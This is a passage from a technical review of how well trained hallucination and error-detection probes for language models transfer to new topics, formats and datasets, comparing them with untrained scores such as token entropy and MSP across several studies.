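Srey and colleagues conclude that the pretrained probes are broadly competitive with untrained methods and can serve as a baseline when no labels exist for the new text. The table supports this for internal variance, but it is unclear what the training achieved. Token entropy, one of the three numbers in internal variance, requires no labels and does as well as internal variance or slightly better on average for all three models. Internal variance needs only one generation, fewer than semantic entropy, but token entropy also needs only one. The best pretrained probe for Qwen, which uses the top token probabilities computed at every layer, averaged 0.69, within a standard error of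 token entropy's 0.68.

Some topics also had near-chance results that the averages don't show. For Gemma, the pretrained internal-variance probe had an AUROC of 0.70 on inventions but 0.51 on books. Only about 29 of Gemma's 637 claims about books were false, so the standard error is about 0.05 and the true value could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.61. Token entropy did no better on books, at 0.52, so the difficulty isn't specific to trained probes. The usefulness of some probe inputs also depended heavily on the model. A pretrained probe on the ratio of attention to the prompt and the answer averaged 0.62 for Llama and 0.49 for Gemma.

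*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) isolates the change of format more cleanly. The researchers trained linear probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in text generated by Llama 3.1 8B. On long text, probes trained only on trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC than probes trained on long text, and more trivia examples did not close the gap. On trivia, probes trained on long text scored less than 0.05 lower than those trained on trivia.

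A new subject reduced detectors' performance far less than a new answer format did. Obeso and colleagues trained their main linear probe mostly on long texts, with some trivia. Its AUROC was 0.85 on new prompts similar to its training data and 0.86 on medical prompts, a subject absent from that data. The AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.76 to 0.65 between the same two sets. As with the uncertainty head, one automatic procedure labelled both the training and test data. A person agreed with its labels on 84% of 50 sampled items. In a test with planted errors, the procedure caught 81% of the errors but also rejected 16% of the unchanged items. For an operator without labels for a new subject, a detector trained on long answers about other subjects is therefore a better choice than one trained on short answers.

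### What a few hundred labels add

Srey and colleagues also measured how a probe improves with labels from the text it will score. The table shows results for Qwen with a linear probe on the last hidden state.

| Training labels | First set of biographies | Average of eight other sets |
|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 short answers | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 64 biography claims | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 128 biography claims | 0.72 | 0.61 |
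| 256 biography claims | 0.78 | 0.62 |

On the biographies, training on 64 biography labels worked better than training on 7,000 labels from another format. The gain over the best method that needs no biography labels is smaller. For Qwen, an average of three pretrained probes reached an AUROC of 0.74, so using 256 biography labels instead added about 0.04. For Gemma, the best probe trained on biographies reached 0.76, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy. For Llama, the labels added nothing, because internal variance reached about 0.77 whether or not it was trained on biographies. Each of these values has a standard error of about 0.02, and the best method in each comparison was chosen after seeing the results.

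The 0.78 could also be too high if claims from the same biography appeared in both the training and test data, because the probe could then learn which people the model is often wrong about.

The new labels helped much less outside the text they came from, even on other biographies. One of the eight other sets also consists of biographies, but it covers more famous people and uses a slightly different prompt. On that set, the probe trained on 256 claims scored only 0.65 for Qwen and 0.56 for both Gemma and Llama. GPT-5.4-mini had reference texts when it labelled the first set of biographies but not the second, so a change in the labels may account for part of the drop.

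The first set of biographies was also unusually good for training. About 67% of Qwen's claims in it were false, so 256 labels included roughly 170 false claims and 85 true ones. On a topic where 10% of claims are false, 256 labels would include only about 26 false ones, and a probe would probably learn more slowly. None of these studies tested starting with a pretrained probe and adjusting it with a few new labels, which Srey and colleagues suggest as a next step.

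An operator would also need some of those labels to check the detector before relying on it. With 26 false claims and 230 true ones, a measured AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.06, even if the claims are independent. That is precise enough to show that a detector has stopped working on the new topic, but not to confirm a gain of 0.04 from retraining.

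## Probes tested on increasingly different data

A detector trained on biographies worked fairly well on claims about films, while probes trained on short answers often failed on claims in longer text. Those tests differed in their models, labels and amounts of training data, so they do not show how quickly a probe gets worse as the data become less like its training data. To measure this, *Hidden Failures in Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) trained more than 2,000 probes. Its evaluation, ProbeDrift, is the five-setting test mentioned above, and it scores whole answers instead of separate claims.

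### Five sets of training data

ProbeDrift has six test sets. Answers in SciQ (science exam questions), TriviaQA and CoQA average about two words. Those in PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research) and two sets of news summaries, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, average 21 to 54 words. The main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For each test set, Stacey and colleagues trained every type of probe on five different sets of data. The table shows the five for TriviaQA.

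| Setting | Training data when the test set is TriviaQA |
|---|---|
| Same dataset | 1,800 answers from TriviaQA |
| One dataset left out | 200 from each of nine other datasets, both questions and summaries |
| One dataset, same task | 1,800 from MedQuAD, a set of medical questions |
| Several datasets, other task | 600 from each of three summary datasets |
| One dataset, other task | 1,800 from SamSum, a set of chat summaries |

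When the test set consists of summaries, the roles reverse, and "other task" means question answering.

Every probe is trained on a total of 1,800 examples, so if a probe trained on unfamiliar data does worse, a smaller training set isn't the cause.

The order of difficulty is only approximate. MedQuAD counts as the same task as TriviaQA because both contain questions, but its reference answers are passages from health websites, while TriviaQA's are usually a name or a date. Training a probe on one and testing it on the other therefore changes both the subject and the answer length.

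### Short answers

The table gives PRR for Llama, averaged over the three short-answer sets, using AlignScore to grade the answers. The first two rows are versions of SAPLMA that read different layers, and the uncertainty head is Shelmanov and colleagues' design.

| Score | Same dataset | One left out | One, same task | Several, other task | One, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer probe | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
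| Last-layer probe | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Uncertainty head, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Uncertainty head, two layers | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| MSP, untrained | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

MSP uses no training data, so its result is the same in every column. The middle-layer probe scores 0.06 higher than MSP on familiar data, but 0.11 lower when the training data excludes the test dataset and 0.22 to 0.31 lower in the other three settings. Labeling 1,800 answers to train such a probe therefore brings a small improvement over MSP if the questions stay the same, but the probe may do much worse than MSP if they change. On Gemma, the middle-layer probe scored lower than MSP even on familiar data (0.58 compared with 0.64).

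These figures come from one training run per probe. Stacey and colleagues repeated some of the Llama runs with five random seeds on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA. The middle-layer probe trained on several datasets from the other task had an average PRR of 0.22 (standard deviation 0.05), compared with 0.30 in the original run. With one dataset left out, the average was 0.31 instead of 0.36. The table may therefore slightly overstate this probe's performance on unfamiliar data.

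Large negative values are also less meaningful than they look. On SciQ, the last-layer probe trained on the other task had a PRR of −0.33 in the original run but averaged −0.02 over five seeds. Its ranking was therefore unreliable rather than reversed.

### Why training can make a good signal worse

Hidden states contain information about correctness in all of these datasets, since a probe trained on the same dataset can find it, but the pattern differs between datasets. Stacey and colleagues reduced Llama's hidden states to the two combinations of values that best predicted answer quality in the training data. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation between predicted and actual quality was 0.54 when the training data also came from TriviaQA, 0.26 when TriviaQA was left out, and 0.27 when the training data were summaries. On PubMedQA, the correlation fell from 0.35 with training on the same dataset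 to slightly below zero in the other two settings.

A comparison between MSP and a probe that reads only token probabilities makes the problem clearer. On SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA, this probe had an average PRR of 0.43 over Llama and Gemma when it was tested on the dataset it had learned from. After training on the other task, its PRR was 0.04. Yet untrained MSP averages about 0.44 on the same sets. (These averages count values below zero as zero.)

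One possible reason is that token probabilities relate to quality differently in summaries than in trivia answers. On Llama's XSum summaries, MSP has a PRR of −0.13, so the more probable summaries tended to get lower grades. A probe trained on XSum could learn to treat high probability as a sign of low quality and then do the same on trivia, where MSP's PRR is 0.69. This can't happen with MSP, which always assigns higher confidence to more probable outputs.

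### Long answers

The results for long answers look very different, mainly because MSP does not work on them.

| Score, Llama | Same dataset | One left out | One, same task | Several, other task | One, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer probe | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Last-layer probe | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Uncertainty head, one layer | 0.31 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
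| MSP, untrained | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Here a probe is worth training if the operator has labels from the same dataset, because its PRR of 0.32 is much better than anything available without them. Without such labels, both the probes and the untrained methods are close to chance. Stacey and colleagues tried nine untrained methods on Llama, including DegMat and semantic entropy, and the best averaged 0.10. DegMat had a PRR of 0.30 on XSum in the LM-Polygraph benchmark, which used older models, but only 0.06 here.

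They also tested the published probe of Obeso and colleagues, which was trained on about 10,000 examples. Its PRR averaged 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones. However, that probe flags invented details within a text, and this test treated each summary of about 50 words as a single item. A summary can be poor without containing an invented name.

### A different grader for long answers

The training labels and test grades in these tables both came from AlignScore, which may grade long answers poorly. One of the researchers chose the better answer in 50 pairs per dataset without seeing the grades. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, AlignScore's agreement with these choices was 0.84 on TriviaQA but 0.32 on XSum (95% interval 0.04 to 0.56). A GPT-5 judge scored 0.94 on TriviaQA and 0.52 on XSum.

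Stacey and colleagues therefore tried the judge's labels as well. The next table covers PubMedQA only, with the middle-layer probe on Llama.

| Training labels | Test labels | Same dataset | One left out | Several, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | Judge | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Judge | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| Judge | Judge | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

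When the same judge labels both the training and test data, the probe keeps a good part of its ability on unfamiliar data. This suggests that probes for long answers can sometimes transfer. However, the result comes from one dataset and one model, and the drop to 0.31 in the supposedly easier setting suggests a lot of noise. Using the same judge for both sets of labels could also have inflated the result.

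The strangest result is in the third row, where a probe that ranks PubMedQA answers very well by the judge's labels ranks them slightly worse than chance by AlignScore, even though the dataset is the same. The two graders must be measuring quite different things. Format may be part of the explanation, because AlignScore gave low grades to some Llama answers that were just "yes" or "no", while a judge could well accept a correct "yes".

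Changing only the test labels helps less across the long-answer sets as a whole. When probes are trained on AlignScore labels and tested on the judge's labels, the three long-answer sets average 0.33 on familiar data and between 0.08 and 0.14 in the other settings. The labels therefore explain part of the collapse, but there is no evidence yet that better labels would remove it on summaries.

The middle-layer probe also scores higher on short answers under the judge's labels, averaging 0.68 on familiar data and 0.31 to 0.54 elsewhere. MSP's results under these labels are not available, so it is unclear whether the probe would have beaten MSP.

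### Choices that look unimportant on familiar data

Most design choices that help a probe on new data make little difference on its training data. The table averages results from six models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA.

| Hidden states that the probe reads | Same dataset | One left out | Several, other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the answer's tokens | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
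| Last layer, average over the answer's tokens | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

On familiar data, the three differ by at most 0.04, so a researcher who tested only on such data might pick any of them. After training on the other task, the first has more than twice the PRR of either alternative. Even leaving one dataset out of training doesn't reveal the benefit of averaging over tokens.

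The middle layer was not best for every model. For Qwen 2.5 3B, using a probe eight layers past the middle raised PRR from 0.03 to 0.20 when the probe was trained on the other task. The results therefore better support avoiding the last layer than always choosing the exact middle.

The last token may reflect how an answer ends, which depends on the dataset's format. In tests on Llama, probes that read a random token from the answer did much worse than probes that read the last one on familiar data (0.41 compared with 0.58), but better after training on the other task (0.24 compared with 0.16). Probes that read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, as Phillips and colleagues' correctness probe does, did worse than the averaged version in all three settings.

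When one dataset was left out of training, attention to the last two tokens, the main input of the uncertainty head, scored nearly as well as middle-layer hidden states (0.30 compared with 0.32). After training on the other task, the score for attention fell to 0.17, while the score for hidden states fell only to 0.28. This matches Srey and colleagues' result.

The probe's structure mattered less. With middle-layer hidden states as input, SAPLMA networks of two to five layers and a linear probe trained by gradient descent all had a PRR between 0.21 and 0.26 after training on the other task. Fitting the linear probe with an exact formula instead lowered its PRR to 0.05, so the fitting method can matter more than the number of layers.

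The evidence on training labels is less clear. Stacey and colleagues conclude that a probe learns something more general from the judge's labels than from AlignScore's. For Llama's answers to SciQ and TriviaQA, when AlignScore graded the test, switching to the judge's labels for training lowered PRR from 0.69 to 0.66 on familiar data, but raised it from 0.52 to 0.56 with one dataset left out and from 0.35 to 0.36 after training on the other task. These changes are no larger than the variation between training runs. When the judge graded the test, the switch raised PRR by 0.12 on familiar data, 0.11 with one dataset left out and 0.04 after training on the other task, so the benefit was not confined to unfamiliar data.

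### Backing off to an untrained score

If MSP works well on short answers from any dataset and probes work well near their training data, a system can use both and rely on the probe only when an answer resembles that data. Stacey and colleagues propose hybrid back-off, which does this using the Mahalanobis distance. This is the distance between an answer's hidden states and the average of the training data, adjusted for how much the training data vary in each direction.

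The method ranks the new answer's distance among those of training answers. R is that rank as a fraction, close to 0 for a very typical answer and close to 1 for one farther away than almost all of them. The weights are then:

weight on MSP = R + 0.5 if R is at most 0.5, and 1 otherwise

weight on the probe = 1 − weight on MSP

If an answer is farther from the training data than 20% of the training answers are, R is about 0.2, so MSP gets a weight of 0.7 and the probe gets 0.3. If the answer is farther away than half the training answers, the method ignores the probe. The method converts both scores to ranks before combining them so that neither has extra influence because of its scale.

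These weights favor MSP even when new answers come from the same source as the training data. In that case, R should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half the answers use MSP alone, and MSP has an average weight of 0.75 for the other half. Overall, MSP gets seven-eighths of the weight.

On Llama's short answers, the method had a PRR of 0.66 on familiar data, 0.61 with one dataset left out and 0.57 in the other three settings. It beat MSP in the first two settings and matched it in the other three. On Gemma, it beat MSP by 0.03 on familiar data but trailed it by 0.03 with one dataset left out. The method thus prevents the large losses of a probe used alone, but its gain over using no probe is modest. The researchers used SciQ to choose between two versions of the formula, but the Llama results barely change when SciQ is excluded.

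The hybrid does poorly on long answers because it backs off to MSP, which doesn't work on them. On familiar data, where the probe is useful, PRR fell from 0.32 for the probe alone to 0.20 for the hybrid on Llama, and from 0.32 to 0.03 on Gemma. In the other settings, the hybrid's PRR was between −0.10 and 0.01. The hybrid might work with a better fallback for long answers, but none of the untrained scores tested here is an obvious candidate.

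### Why earlier reports were more favourable

Stacey and colleagues surveyed 16 papers on probes and similar trained methods published since 2024. Thirteen of them tested on new data, and no two of these used the same combination of datasets. The tests covered three kinds of shift: leaving one dataset out, training on a single dataset for the same task, and training only on a different task. Stacey and colleagues report that 54% did not test several kinds, but their table shows that six of the 13 (46%) tested only one. The other seven tested two, and none tested all three.

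Testing a method on only one kind of shift can overstate its robustness. On Llama's short answers, an existing hybrid of MSP and a density-based score had a PRR of 0.58 when training and test data matched and 0.59 with one dataset left out, but its PRR fell to −0.14 when it was trained on MedQuAD alone.

Weak comparisons are another reason. Of the 13 papers, six lacked a strong score based on token probabilities and eight lacked a probe on a middle layer. Seven papers reported that their method beat every baseline on new data, but none of them included both comparisons. The only paper that included both, a study of probes trained to predict semantic entropy, did not report beating every baseline on new data.

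A probe can also predict errors well on familiar data yet add little to a strong baseline built from the model's output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first combined the information available from a model's output into one detector, then added hidden states, using the same data splits. This raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended answers and 0.039 on multiple choice.

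The uncertainty head's poor results in ProbeDrift are consistent with its earlier success on new topics. Shelmanov and colleagues trained it on about 58,000 claims and tested it on claims in the same kind of text, while ProbeDrift trained it on 1,800 whole answers and often tested it on a different task. Neither study shows how well the head would do on a new task after training on 58,000 labelled claims.

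More training data helped only a little in the one experiment that varied the amount. With four times as many examples (7,200), the middle-layer probe's PRR on Llama rose from 0.36 to 0.40 with one dataset left out, and from 0.30 to 0.32 after training on the other task. With twice as many, PRR after training on the other task fell from 0.30 to 0.17, which again suggests a lot of noise. The added examples came from the same kinds of data, so the experiment can't show how a much more varied training set would affect PRR.

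ProbeDrift also cannot isolate what causes a drop, because the subject, prompt, answer length and meaning of "correct" all change between trivia and news summaries. A trivia answer is correct if it names the right thing, while AlignScore compares a summary with a reference summary that may have picked out different facts. The largest model tested has 9 billion parameters, so the experiments offer no direct evidence about the leading models of 2026.

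Stacey and colleagues recommend that future studies compare new probes with both a token-probability score and a middle-layer probe, test small and large shifts, include long answers, reuse earlier test sets, and publish failures. Because the full evaluation took more than 10,000 GPU hours, they offer a reduced version with three test sets and two kinds of shift. Its PRR values differ from the full version's by up to 0.09 on average, depending on the setting, so it can detect a large drop in performance but can't reliably rank methods with similar scores.

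### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

The experiment by Yax and colleagues, mentioned at the start, offers one explanation of what a trained score loses on unfamiliar questions. They fine-tuned ten small open models, each with a linear probe attached, to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions covered general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The test questions came from categories absent from the training data, such as ophthalmology.

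Multiple choice makes it possible to separate two things that are easy to confuse. Accuracy on a question is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Consistency is how strongly it favours any one option:

consistency = 1 − entropy of the option probabilities / log(number of options)

If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it favours. But its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

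For Qwen3.5 9B on the held-out medical questions, trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On the held-out arithmetic questions, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), likely because these easy multiplications closely resembled the harder multiplications and easy additions in the training data. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on medical and academic questions, their confidence tracked consistency more closely than accuracy.

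The same pattern appeared among individual questions. Yax and colleagues measured each test question's distance from the 100 most similar training questions. The greater the distance, the closer confidence tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation.

The models learned to follow consistency early in training. On the academic and medical sets, they later learned how accurate they were on the training questions, but this did not extend to the held-out topics. Yax and colleagues compare the later stage to an outside observer who has watched the model answer many questions and knows which ones it gets wrong. Such knowledge helps mainly with similar questions.

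Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right, 20 are errors it would repeat every time and 20 are errors that vary. A score that tracks accuracy perfectly ranks all 60 right answers first, for an AUROC of 1. If the score instead tracks consistency, and the model is also consistent on everything it gets right, the 20 varying errors rank last but the 20 repeated errors tie with the right answers, and AUROC drops to 0.75. Abstaining on the bottom 20 answers lowers the error rate from 40% to 25%, but a stricter threshold can't lower it further because the remaining answers all have the same score.

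This could explain why a probe loses its advantage over MSP on new data, since MSP also tends to be high for answers that a model gives consistently. It can't explain why probes in ProbeDrift fell far below MSP on short answers, because a probe that relied only on consistency should have done about as well as MSP. Those probes must also have relied on patterns from their training data that didn't hold on the new data, as the one trained on token probabilities seems to have done.

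The two studies agree more about which layers to probe. When Yax and colleagues moved the probe from the end of the network to the middle and retrained the models, confidence still followed consistency but lost most of its extra ability to follow accuracy in arithmetic. Middle layers may therefore favour the signal that transfers, while later layers may make it easier to learn which particular questions a model gets wrong. This would fit ProbeDrift's finding that middle-layer probes transfer better. On questions closer to the training data, however, the middle probe did worse, with an average correlation between confidence and accuracy of 0.55 on the held-out categories, compared with 0.73 for the original probe.

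Neither study tests the prediction about confident errors on open-ended answers. Tan and colleagues' probes caught many repeated errors, but they were trained and tested on the same dataset. If trained scores rely on consistency when applied to a new dataset, the probes should lose most of their ability to catch repeated errors there, and less of their ability to catch varying ones. Splitting the errors in each ProbeDrift setting into repeated and varying ones would test this. Tan and colleagues also propose a cross-model probe, which adds a second model's hidden states and requires one pass through that model. It would need the same test because it also learns from labelled examples.
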